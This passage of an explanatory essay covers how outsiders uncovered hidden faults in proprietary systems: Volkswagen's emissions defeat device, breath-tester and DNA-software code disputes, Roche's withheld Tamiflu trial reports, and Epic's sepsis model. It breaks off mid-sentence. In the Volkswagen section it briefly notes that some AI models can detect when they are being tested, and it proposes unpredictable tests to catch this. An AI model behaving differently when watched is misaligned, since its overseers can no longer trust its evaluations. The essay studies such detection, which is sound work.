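In the summer of 2015, while Volkswagen was still giving regulators false explanations, the EPA took a position on whether outsiders should be allowed to examine vehicle software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in a car they own. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and that year it had two proposals for vehicle software, one for repair and modification and one for safety and security research. A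 list kept by the office shows that the EPA wrote to it about both on July 17, two months before accusing Volkswagen.

The EPA opposed the exemptions, fearing that they would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act", as quoted in Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM*. It argued that they would make the act's ban on tampering with emission controls harder to enforce, according to Herron's *EPA opposed DMCA exemption which could enable research of Dieselgate-like software problems*. The concern was reasonable, since an owner who can unlock an engine's software can also make the engine more powerful but more polluting.

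Techdirt replied that copyright law was the wrong tool, and that if Congress wanted to ban tampering with car software it could do so openly. Herron pointed out that Volkswagen itself had subverted the controls, while the law kept independent researchers out. The EPA's argument is much stronger against changing code than against reading it, and a rule can allow reading without allowing changes. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office issues DMCA exemptions for automotive software, jailbreaking smart TVs* (2015), the exemption granted that October let owners alter their vehicles' software, but not in ways that broke EPA rules, and it did not cover repairers working for them. A separate exemption covered good-faith security research.

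It is hard to say whether an earlier exemption would have exposed Volkswagen sooner. Before the road study, researchers had little reason to search millions of lines of code for a cheat. The cheat was also inside a function that Bosch's documents called the "acoustic condition".

### Reading the firmware

Contag and colleagues knew what to look for because Volkswagen had already confessed. They collected firmware, the software stored in the engine control unit, from hobbyists and from a Volkswagen website for repair shops. They also bought or downloaded leaked Bosch documents. They could not be certain the documents were authentic, but they checked key parts against the code, and those parts matched.

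After working out by hand how the detector operated, the researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff to find it in other versions of the software. Without running the code, CurveDiff searched for places where the software looked up the same time on two curves and compared both results with the distance driven. It then extracted each pair of curves and checked whether any official test fitted between them. This method did not depend on Bosch's name for the function, and it took less than two minutes per file on average.

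The team ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware files and could analyze 924 of them. CurveDiff found the detector in 406 files, and in 333 of those at least one pair of curves was active. In at least 247 files, the detector's signal changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. Four files from December 2014, all for the Volkswagen Passat, also contained the steering check, although California had been investigating for months by then.

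After a German environmental group reported that the diesel Fiat 500X exceeded emission limits, the team also examined that model by hand and found a simpler device. For the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, or about 27 minutes, the software could clean the NOx trap on a schedule that Bosch's documents labeled "homologation", the term for official approval. After that, it could use only the "real driving" schedule, which cleaned the trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, but a timer does not strictly need to detect one, since official tests are short. CurveDiff could not have found this device because it only looks for curves.

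### Excess emissions and intent

After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. Many manufacturers did not deny reducing emission controls on the road but said that legal exemptions allowed it, so a road test could not settle whether a manufacturer had cheated.

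Volkswagen's code was much harder to excuse, because protecting an engine from damage does not require a stored copy of the FTP-75's distance curve. The function's purpose was clear from the code, but the evidence of who at Volkswagen knew about it came from the company's emails and admissions. In May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that the Audi software they were using as the basis for the device was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it in that form. When engineers objected again that November, a manager told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. Employees deleted thousands of documents shortly before and after the confession, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them.

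Regulators have since made their tests harder for a car's software to recognize. Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General, which reviewed the failure in *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), that the agency had missed no clear red flags, Fox Business reported. The EPA now varies the standard cycles at random, invents new ones and measures cars on the road, and by 2018 these methods had caught at least one other manufacturer, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Such tests can narrow down the cause of a change in emissions without access to the car's code. If emissions jump when a tester turns the steering wheel of a car on a dynamometer and changes nothing else, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

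Manufacturers cannot prepare for unpredictable tests and may call them unfair. Regulators can limit this problem by keeping the published test for certification and using unpredictable ones to check for cheating. The same approach could help with any product that can detect when it is being tested, including some AI models.

In January 2015, the California Air Resources Board refused to certify Volkswagen's larger 3.0-liter diesels for 2016 until Audi, the subsidiary that made the engines, confirmed that they did not share the smaller cars' problem. Audi employees gave a false assurance on March 24, and the board approved the cars the next day. After Volkswagen's confession in September, the board tried a new screening test on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. On November 2, the board told the company about the test in a letter (California Air Resources Board, 2015), and the EPA accused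 Volkswagen of using a defeat device in the larger engines. Volkswagen denied it, but Audi admitted to one 17 days later.

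## Breath testers and DNA software in court

Researchers read Volkswagen's engine code only after the company had admitted cheating. People accused of crimes have tried to read code much earlier, because the output of a breath tester or a DNA program may be the main evidence against them. They ask a judge to make the manufacturer hand over the source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. Manufacturers usually reply that the code is a trade secret and that tests on known samples show the product works. Some judges have ordered disclosure anyway, which makes it possible to compare what code reviewers found with what earlier tests missed.

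### The Alcotest breath tester

In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, twenty people facing drunk-driving charges challenged the results of the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester from Draeger Safety Diagnostics. Police in 17 of the state's 21 counties used it. A blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% is enough to prove the offense in New Jersey, so a small error could decide a case.

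The machine measures each breath in two ways. It shines infrared light through the sample and measures how much of the light the alcohol absorbs, and it passes a small part of the sample to a fuel cell, which turns alcohol into an electric current. A driver normally gives two breaths, which produce four readings. If these agree closely enough, the machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. Draeger promoted the two methods as "completely independent", which would make their agreement strong evidence that both were right.

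The court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hear the evidence. King proposed a protective order, which would let named people examine secret material but not disclose it. Draeger declined to join the case and refused to show its source code on any terms. In February 2007, after four months of hearings, King concluded without the code that the Alcotest was reliable. Draeger then asked to join the case, and that April the Supreme Court ordered a code review. The justices thought the defendants' constitutional rights called for more than correct measurements of known samples, though they saw "considerable force" in the argument that it hardly matters how a machine works if those measurements are always correct.

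The New Jersey Supreme Court wanted a single independent software company to do the review, and its 2007 order in *State v. Chun* set a 90-day deadline for the report. The two sides could not agree on a company, so each hired its own. Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess* reports that the defendants hired Base One Technologies and Draeger hired SysTest Labs.

The most serious fault affected drivers who had to give a third breath because the first two disagreed. Three breaths produce six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four, and the software could lose the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. Suppose the first breath reads about 0.11 by both methods, the second reads 0.081 by infrared and 0.079 by fuel cell, and the third reads 0.082 and 0.083. The first breath differs from the other two, so the machine should take the lowest of the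 other four readings, 0.079, and report it as 0.07, which is under the limit. The faulty software would skip that reading and report 0.08, which is enough to convict.

Draeger's own expert found this fault. Tests with solutions of known strength were unlikely to reveal it, because repeated samples of one solution normally agree and so don't trigger a third. The state had also doubled the allowed difference between readings, so fewer drivers gave a third breath.

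Both code reviewers missed another feature, which a Draeger programmer, Brian Shaffer, disclosed only near the end of his testimony. An aging fuel cell reacts more slowly and starts to read low. When the machine detected this, it raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between that reading and the infrared one. If infrared gave 0.084 and the fuel cell 0.080, the machine could print 0.081 for the fuel cell. The two methods were therefore not completely independent. The justices agreed that this undercut Draeger's marketing, but they found the correction scientifically sound and too small to cause an innocent driver to be convicted.

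Draeger had also switched off a routine that shut the machine down after a severe error. Most of the experts thought such an error would freeze the machine rather than make it print a wrong number. The defendants' expert reported thousands of other programming errors, which the justices regarded as matters of style.

The court accepted the Alcotest with conditions. The machine had measured known solutions accurately, and of the main software issues only the memory fault could produce a wrong result. Even then, the printout listed all six readings correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate past results from them. The court also restored the tighter limit on how far readings could differ and barred prosecutors from relying on old results that exceeded it. The state had to get the software corrected and recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year.

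In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that Alcotest results were unreliable where the person calibrating the machine had skipped a thermometer check. No code review could have found this problem.

### Likelihood ratios

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a set of locations where people differ. At each location a person has two variants, one from each parent. When a clean sample comes from one person, an analyst can read the variants and compare them with a suspect's. A swab from a gun may contain traces of several people. Some of their variants may not show up, which analysts call drop-out, and contamination may add stray ones. Programs for "probabilistic genotyping" estimate how well a suspect's DNA fits such a mixture.

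They express the answer as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's account, and a ratio below 1 supports the defense's.

Suppose a clean sample and the suspect share a pair of variants that one person in 50 has at the first location. The sample would be certain to show this pair if the suspect were the source and would have a 1 in 50 chance of showing it if someone else were, so the ratio is 50. If the ratios at two more locations are 20 and 10, the program multiplies all three to get 10,000. The odds of guilt are not 10,000 to 1, because in a city of a million people about 100 would fit the sample equally well. Without other evidence, the suspect would have only about a 1% chance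 of being the source.

Two programs can give different results because they use different assumptions about how many people contributed to the mixture, how often variants present in the DNA go undetected (drop-out), and how common each variant is in the population. Suppose the suspect has variants A and B, but the sample shows only A. The rarer a program assumes drop-out to be, the more strongly the missing B counts against a match. Because the program multiplies its results across locations, a twofold difference at each of ten locations becomes a roughly thousandfold difference overall.

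*When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree* (Matthews, Northup and colleagues, 2020) describes a fingernail sample analyzed by two widely used commercial programs. Both results favored excluding the person, but TrueAllele's figure was in the trillions and STRmix's was only 666, which the laboratory treated as uninformative. Matthews and colleagues also ran three other programs on one set of laboratory-made mixtures. On average, all three distinguished contributors from non-contributors, but their likelihood ratios differed in size even when the team matched the settings as closely as possible. In one program, changing the assumed drop-out rate alone moved the average result for true contributors across the line between inclusion and exclusion.

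In the New York case *People v. Hillary*, two DNA programs gave conflicting results, and defense lawyers persuaded the judge to exclude the STRmix results, according to The Legal Aid Society's *DNA Unit*.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's crime laboratory, developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and began using it in April 2011. Although the laboratory was public, it called the code proprietary and for years refused to show it to defendants, even under a protective order.

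Some experts doubted FST before any outsider had read the code. In 2014 a Brooklyn judge excluded its results from two cases, and in 2017 he excluded them from two more, citing doubts about its acceptance among scientists. Almost every other judge admitted FST results, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

In 2016, Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order disclosure of the code, in the federal gun-possession case of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns, and FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for one and 66 million for the other. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer working for the defense, reviewed the code and found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed.

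At each location, the function added up the population frequencies of the observed variants. If the total reached 97% in any of four population groups, it dropped the location from the calculation. For example, three variants with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 18% add up to 98%, so FST would ignore that location. This usually removes little useful evidence, because nearly everyone's variants are among those three. But if a suspect has a rare fourth variant that does not appear in the sample, dropping the location removes evidence pointing to innocence.

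The laboratory had taken FST offline within months of its introduction because of a mathematical problem. It rewrote part of the code, ran what it called a performance check, and put the program back into use that summer. It did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved FST. The original study could not have detected the function, because the laboratory added it afterward. Running the same samples through the old and new versions would have revealed the change, but outsiders did not have access to either version.

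Adams saw the function after about five years, and the public could see it about a year later, when Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 cases and replaced it with a newer program, though it still defended FST's science.

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) measured the function's effect by running FST with and without it on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them. The verbal rating of the evidence (such as "strong support") changed in 2.9% of 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and people who had contributed to them. In 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed, the function created four false inclusions and corrected five. Where the rating changed, it moved toward exclusion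 73 times and toward inclusion 43 times.

These results do not suggest that the function was generally biased against defendants, and Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory intended it to be. However, a defendant whom the function did disadvantage could not have known that FST had discarded favorable evidence.

### TrueAllele and protective orders

TrueAllele belongs to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in April 2017, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask. The DNA from the revolver did not meet the standards for conventional analysis, so prosecutors turned to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to both items. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so they could challenge the program's reliability before trial.

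Cybergenetics offered to let an expert inspect the code under video surveillance. The expert could take notes only by hand and would face an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The trial judge denied Pickett's request.

The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), reversed that decision and ordered access under a protective order. The judges had no evidence of a fault in TrueAllele, but they thought Perlin's estimate showed why an expert needed to run and test the code instead of copying it out by hand. They left the exact terms to the trial judge, but pointed to a model order that a federal court in California uses in patent cases. That order allows experts to print portions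 of code and contains no automatic penalty, though a court can still punish a breach as contempt. Pickett's proposal excluded anyone with an interest in competing software.

A protective order is a form of confidential inspection, like several arrangements now proposed for AI developers. The inspector works for someone with a strong reason to look for faults, but the order can hide those faults along with the code. Until Caproni lifted the order on FST, Adams could not discuss his full findings with other defendants' lawyers, although Johnson's lawyer said that the criticism affected every result the program had produced, as ProPublica reported. A narrower order could protect the code while letting the expert publish a description of any serious error.

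### Validation or code review

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognize a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. This privilege lets an owner withhold a secret even if it is relevant to the case. Wexler argues that it harms defendants and gives owners more protection than they need, because judges can already reject irrelevant requests and issue protective orders, and a defendant is not trying to sell a competing product.

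*Pickett* does not go that far. Once a company shows that its code is a trade secret, the defendant must demonstrate a specific need for it. The judge considers how precise the request is, whether expert evidence supports it, whether a protective order can keep the code secret, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett had a detailed statement from Adams, who had already reviewed FST and STRmix. A defendant who cannot afford such an expert may struggle to explain why code the defense has never seen is likely to matter.

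Perlin replies that validation studies are the best test of a program and that its code is immaterial to a criminal case. By 2021 there were 36 such studies of TrueAllele, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals, and Cybergenetics let others test the program online. The digital rights group EFF objects that software vendors cannot claim both that their code contains valuable secrets and that experts have thoroughly vetted their methods. A company can make both claims if it publishes its method and keeps the code that carries it out secret, but experts who approve the method have not checked whether the code follows it.

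The Appellate Division had other reasons to discount the studies. Perlin had written six of the seven published ones and advised on the seventh. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the judges that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than all of the studies. The same gap between the version studied and the version used had let FST's function go unnoticed.

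The judges also argued that a likelihood ratio, unlike a breath reading, has no true value to compare it with. That is true of a single ratio, but testers can check many ratios together. If a program's probabilities are correct, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. Matthews and colleagues ran 28,000 comparisons with FST's hidden function switched on, and only one produced a ratio that high. A program can therefore do well on a demanding output test and still contain an undisclosed routine that changes the results for particular people.

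STRmix offers some support for the makers' side. The judges cited its coding errors as a reason to open TrueAllele's code but acknowledged that testing had found those errors before code review did. Two software experts told the court that one error had affected 60 criminal cases and required new ratios in 24. STRmix (2021) responded that several briefs in *Pickett* contained incorrect information about its software.

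Code review can also miss things. Neither company that examined the Alcotest noticed the fuel-cell correction, and the court learned of it only by questioning the programmer. Pickett's lawyers asked for error reports, records of changes and test results as well as the code, and the judges granted access to all of them. Reviewers can use these records to decide where to look, and a competitor would learn much less from many of them than from the code.

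### Access since 2021

*Pickett* binds trial courts only in New Jersey, and it concerns new DNA software whose reliability a judge has yet to rule on. Earlier courts had mostly refused to order disclosure of the code. Cybergenetics had claimed trade secrecy in more than ten cases and won every time, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, although it had also provided code under a protective order. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele evidence even though the defense had not seen the code. In 2019, 2021 and 2024, members of Congress introduced a bill to end the trade secret privilege in federal criminal cases. As of 2026, a defendant's chance of seeing the code still depends heavily on which court hears the case.

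Disputes can also outlast the software's use. In *People v Burrus* (New York Supreme Court, Kings County, 2023), a defendant was still trying to exclude FST evidence more than six years after the laboratory had stopped using the program. Other defendants never reach a hearing. Thompson's *A Black Box, a Guilty Plea, and an Uncertain Truth* discusses a Southern California case that involved DNA software and a guilty plea. A plea usually ends a case before anyone examines the program, so an error may go unnoticed even where the law would have given the defendant access to the code.

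## Roche and the Tamiflu trial data

Defendants challenging a breath tester or a DNA program could usually read the validation studies but not the code. Outsiders studying the influenza drug Tamiflu could look up its active ingredient, oseltamivir, in a patent, but they could not see most of the evidence about the drug. Roche, the Swiss company that sells Tamiflu, shared the full reports of its clinical trials only with regulators.

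Oseltamivir blocks an enzyme that newly formed influenza viruses use to escape from an infected cell. The FDA approved it in 1999 and the European Union in 2002. Regulators broadly agreed that it shortened the illness if patients took it within 48 hours of the first symptoms. The dispute was over the bigger claim that it prevented complications such as pneumonia and kept people out of the hospital.

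### The claims and the stockpiles

In 2003 Laurent Kaiser and colleagues published a pooled analysis, supported by Roche, of ten trials that the company had run in the late 1990s. They reported that among patients with confirmed influenza, 1.7% of those on a placebo were hospitalized, compared with 0.7% of those on Tamiflu. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most and perhaps all of the later official claims about the drug's benefits to Kaiser's paper. The US health department said that Tamiflu would cut hospitalizations and save lives. The Australian regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that it reduced complications.

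Governments bought Tamiflu in bulk. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it before the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Britain spent £424 million on almost 40 million units between 2006 and 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), and another £136 million on Relenza, a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline.

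The British health department's business case assumed that treatment would cut both hospital admissions and deaths by 40% to 50%. The department's scientific advisers had inferred this figure partly from unpublished evidence. The government paper that used the figure also stated that no published evidence showed that treatment reduced deaths, and that the evidence on complications and admissions was very limited.

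The purchase may have been sensible anyway. In the business case, the net benefit of Britain's pandemic measures was around £32 billion a year in the worst case, and the National Audit Office thought a stockpile for 25% to 50% of the population was likely to be worth its cost even on more cautious assumptions. But a buyer who doesn't know how well a drug works cannot sensibly choose between 25% and 50%, or compare the drug with other ways of spending the money.

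### Eight unpublished trials

Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence, had relied on the Kaiser analysis in an earlier review. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the reviewers could not check the analysis because eight of the ten trials had never been published in full. The reviewers, led by the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson, asked for the data but did not get it. That December they updated their review in the BMJ, a medical journal, and withdrew their support for the claim about complications. The journal's editor later wrote that they no longer thought the evidence was reliable (Godlee (2012), in *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*).

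The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators after each trial. A report can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables of results. Journal articles leave much of this out. Researchers at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses drugs, compared the two kinds of document on 12 items about a trial's methods and outcomes. Study reports gave complete information 90% of the time and journal articles 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

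### Four years of requests

Roche first replied, in October 2009, that it had already given its reports to another group of experts and that the two projects might conflict. It then offered the reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement, but they declined because they would have had to keep all the data and the agreement's existence secret. A regulator can work under such terms because it can act on what it reads, whereas Cochrane can only publish its reasons, which the agreement would have prevented.

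On December 8, Roche promised in the BMJ to make "full study reports" for the ten trials available within days. It eventually supplied about 3,200 pages, which covered only parts of those reports, and the reviewers did not notice at first that the rest was missing. When they asked for it, and for reports on other trials they had since identified, Roche refused for reasons that kept changing, which Doshi and colleagues list with dates. In August 2010 Roche cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, questioned the reviewers' independence and complained that they copied journalists into their emails. In January 2011 it told the reviewers they already had all the data they required, and in April it said that reviewing such detail was the job of regulators.

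Some of these concerns were legitimate. Study reports contain information about individual patients, and a hostile analyst with thousands of tables can pick out the unflattering ones. But Roche could have blacked out personal details, and the reviewers had published their analysis plan in advance, which makes selective reporting easier to spot. In 2011 the reviewers obtained tens of thousands of pages of Tamiflu reports from the EMA through a freedom of information request. The reports had few redactions, and the reviewers found nothing commercially sensitive in them. The reviewers were not neutral judges of that, but they said Roche never explained its confidentiality concerns in detail.

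No law obliged Roche to release its full trial reports. Richard Bacon, a member of the British parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, complained in its *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014) that manufacturers were "routinely and legally" withholding full trial results. Since the law could not compel Roche, the BMJ tried to embarrass it into releasing the reports. In October 2012 the journal launched a campaign for open trial data, and Godlee wrote publicly to a member of Roche's board. GlaxoSmithKline supplied its Relenza reports early in 2013. Roche agreed in April to release its own and had done so by September, about four years after the first request, according to Torjesen's *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (2014). The company told PMLive that it had handed over all 77 reports.

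### What the reports showed

In April 2014, the reviewers published their new analysis, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014). It included 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened the time until symptoms eased by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It also prevented about one case of symptomatic influenza for every 33 people who took it before they were sick.

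They found no significant effect on hospital admissions. The difference between the groups was 0.15 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extended roughly 0.8 to 0.9 points on either side of zero. Admissions were rare in these trials, so this result is less decisive than it sounds. If 2% of untreated patients went to the hospital, the drug could have prevented about two in five admissions, or caused that many extra, and still fit within such an interval.

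The results for pneumonia depended on how doctors diagnosed it. Overall, the share of patients who reported pneumonia was one percentage point lower among those on Tamiflu. But five trials had doctors record pneumonia on a more detailed form, and in those the difference was small enough to be due to chance. No treatment trial reported results for pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials did not settle whether the drug reduced complications.

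The harms were clearer. Tamiflu caused one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated and one of nausea for every 28. About one extra psychiatric event occurred for every 94 people taking it for prevention.

Some of what the reviewers found would have been very hard to learn from the journals. They found serious adverse events in trials whose published papers had reported none. In 11 of the Tamiflu studies, the placebo looked different from the drug, which might have let patients or doctors guess who was getting which. The reviewers put the study reports in a public archive, which the James Lind Library links to, so anyone can now check their work.

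### Replies and later analyses

Roche's British medical director, Daniel Thurley, called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and said the company stood by its data. Pulse Today's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* reported an objection from Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London. She said most of the trials had enrolled previously healthy adults in years of mild seasonal influenza, so they provided little evidence about vulnerable patients or a severe pandemic.

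A 2015 Lancet reanalysis by Joanna Dobson and colleagues reached conclusions much closer to Roche's position. They used individual patient records from nine trials, and their funding came from a foundation that had received a grant from Roche. They found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 25 hours in adults with confirmed influenza and cut their hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%.

| Analysis | Patients compared | Hospital admissions |
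|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues, 2003 | Those with confirmed influenza | 0.7% on Tamiflu, 1.7% on placebo |
| Jefferson and colleagues, 2014 | All adults treated in the trials | No significant difference |
| Dobson and colleagues, 2015 | Adults with confirmed influenza | 0.6% on Tamiflu, 1.7% on placebo |

Much of the disagreement comes from which participants the analysts counted. Many people who enter an influenza trial with a fever and a cough turn out to have something else. If two-thirds of the participants had influenza and the drug did nothing for the others, a benefit of 25 hours would shrink to about 17 hours across the whole group, which is almost exactly the Cochrane figure. Similarly, a reduction in admissions of 1.1 percentage points would shrink to about 0.7, which is within the Cochrane interval.

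Dobson's choice makes sense if the question is what the drug does to influenza. But doctors often prescribe it before they have a test result, so the average over everyone treated is closer to what a health service gets for its money. The reviewers also objected that trials confirmed many infections by looking for a fourfold rise in antibodies, which fewer patients showed on Tamiflu than on placebo (the ratio was 0.92). If the drug itself weakens the antibody response, an analysis of infected patients leaves out some in the treated group whom it would have counted in the placebo group, and the comparison is no longer properly randomized.

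Later evidence has mostly supported the skeptics on hospital admissions. *Antiviral Medications for Treatment of Nonsevere Influenza* (2025) pooled 73 trials of several drugs, with 34,332 participants. Even in high-risk patients, Tamiflu had little or no effect on admissions, with an estimated reduction of 0.4 percentage points and an interval from a 1.0-point reduction to a 0.4-point increase. Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 18 hours, which the analysts judged unimportant.

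In 2026, trial results cast doubt on giving Tamiflu to the sickest patients. The World Health Organization (WHO) had earlier narrowed its listing of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) as an essential medicine to critically ill people in the hospital, according to *WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir*. Burrell, Webb and Cheng, investigators in the international REMAP-CAP trial, write in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* that no earlier randomized trial had tested the drug in intensive care. Their trial did so with 442 patients. ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu "Pre-Release"* (2026) reports that about 20% of those on Tamiflu died within 90 days, compared with 13.7% of those given no antiviral, and that the investigators put the probability that the drug was harmful at about 98%.

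This result may not apply to patients who are less ill or who start treatment sooner. The committee monitoring RECOVERY, another large trial, reviewed the REMAP-CAP data and saw no reason to change its own study (Sandercock 2026, *RECOVERY trial DMC report*). As of September, CDC guidance still recommended oseltamivir for hospitalized patients. Even an early release of Roche's reports could not have answered this question, because the company's trials had not enrolled hospitalized patients. But full access would have let health agencies see sooner that they were extrapolating.

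### What the regulators had seen

Roche argued that regulators had already reviewed its data. That was partly true, but the regulators had reached different conclusions. The FDA asks companies for data on each patient and can run its own analysis. It concluded that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, made Roche say so on the label, and in April 2000 cited the company for claiming otherwise. The EMA's product information stated that the drug reduced complications significantly, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

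Outsiders could not see why the two agencies disagreed. The FDA did not publicly explain the discrepancy and, according to Doshi and colleagues, never challenged the American health agencies that were making the larger claims. A foreign health ministry reading the American label had no access to the analysis behind it, so it could not compare that analysis with the EMA's.

The agencies had not all seen the same evidence. The EMA did not hold the full study reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had not asked for them. Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, assured parliament that European regulators had received everything on Tamiflu. Cochrane then sent the Public Accounts Committee a list of large trials for which the EMA had been able to supply only part of a report or none of it. NICE, which advises the British health service on which drugs to use, had no legal power to demand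 data from manufacturers. It relied on a declaration by a company's British medical director, who might not know about trials abroad, and it had no routine access to the MHRA's data.

So confidential inspection did produce an early skeptical verdict in this case, but it did not get that verdict, with its reasons, to the people spending the money. The same weakness matters when AI developers file safety reports that only a government may read. It also makes the detection lag hard to state. The FDA contradicted Roche within months of approving the drug, but almost 11 years passed between the Kaiser paper and the first independent review of the full trial reports, and that review left the claim about complications unproven rather than refuted.

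### Europe opens the files

The EMA had begun releasing more documents on request in late 2010, and the Cochrane reviewers got their first large batch this way. Senior European regulators replied to Doshi and colleagues in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012). They accepted that the old secrecy could not last, but worried about patients' privacy and careless or biased reanalyses, and noted that independent researchers have conflicts of interest too.

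The EMA then adopted a policy of publishing clinical reports without waiting for a request. It covers reports that companies submit from January 2015 onward to get a drug approved, which the agency publishes after making its decision. A company may propose redactions, but it must justify each one, and the EMA decides. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen. To download them, users must prove their identity and promise not to use them commercially. The promise is meant to stop rivals from using the reports to win approval for their own products. The policy does not yet cover data on individual patients, so an outsider could not use it to repeat an analysis like Dobson's.

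The first reports appeared in October 2016. The agency suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, made an exception for COVID-19 products, and restarted in stages from 2023. Reports on older drugs remain available only on request, so the policy does little to address the Public Accounts Committee's main complaint, which concerned medicines already in use.

Companies challenged the release of documents in court. PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the EMA from disclosing a study report on Translarna, its drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and argued that such reports should be presumed confidential as a whole. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2018. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld that decision in January 2020, although an adviser to the court had recommended siding with the company. Under these rulings, a company can still keep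 a passage secret, but only if it identifies the passage and explains concretely how its release would harm the business, which Roche never had to do for the Cochrane reviewers.

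## Epic's sepsis alarm and Evolv's weapons scanner

Anyone who wanted to check Roche's claims about Tamiflu had to get documents from Roche or a regulator. Customers of a predictive product may have their own outcome data to check it against. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, sold US hospitals an AI model that warns of sepsis. Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sold schools and stadiums an AI scanner that it said could find weapons. Both products were proprietary, and independent evidence later contradicted claims about them. Epic's customers already had that evidence in their own records. Evolv's customers mostly had to rely on a report that Evolv had helped to edit.

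### Scoring a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can make organs fail. About one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognize sepsis as it develops. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a risk score from a patient's electronic record, and the software alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

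Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three patients without it score 5, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

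Changing the threshold changes the number of alerts but not the AUC. With a threshold of 6, the model in this example catches one of the two sepsis cases and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 4, it catches both but also raises a false alarm for the patient without sepsis who scored 5. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that the model catches, from 50% to 100%.

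### What Michigan's records showed

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA Internal Medicine what they described as the first independent test of the model. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospitals had the model's scores for these patients, and the patients' charts showed who had developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays.

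Epic's documents and earlier reports put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. With a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. At about those rates, 1,000 stays would turn out like this:

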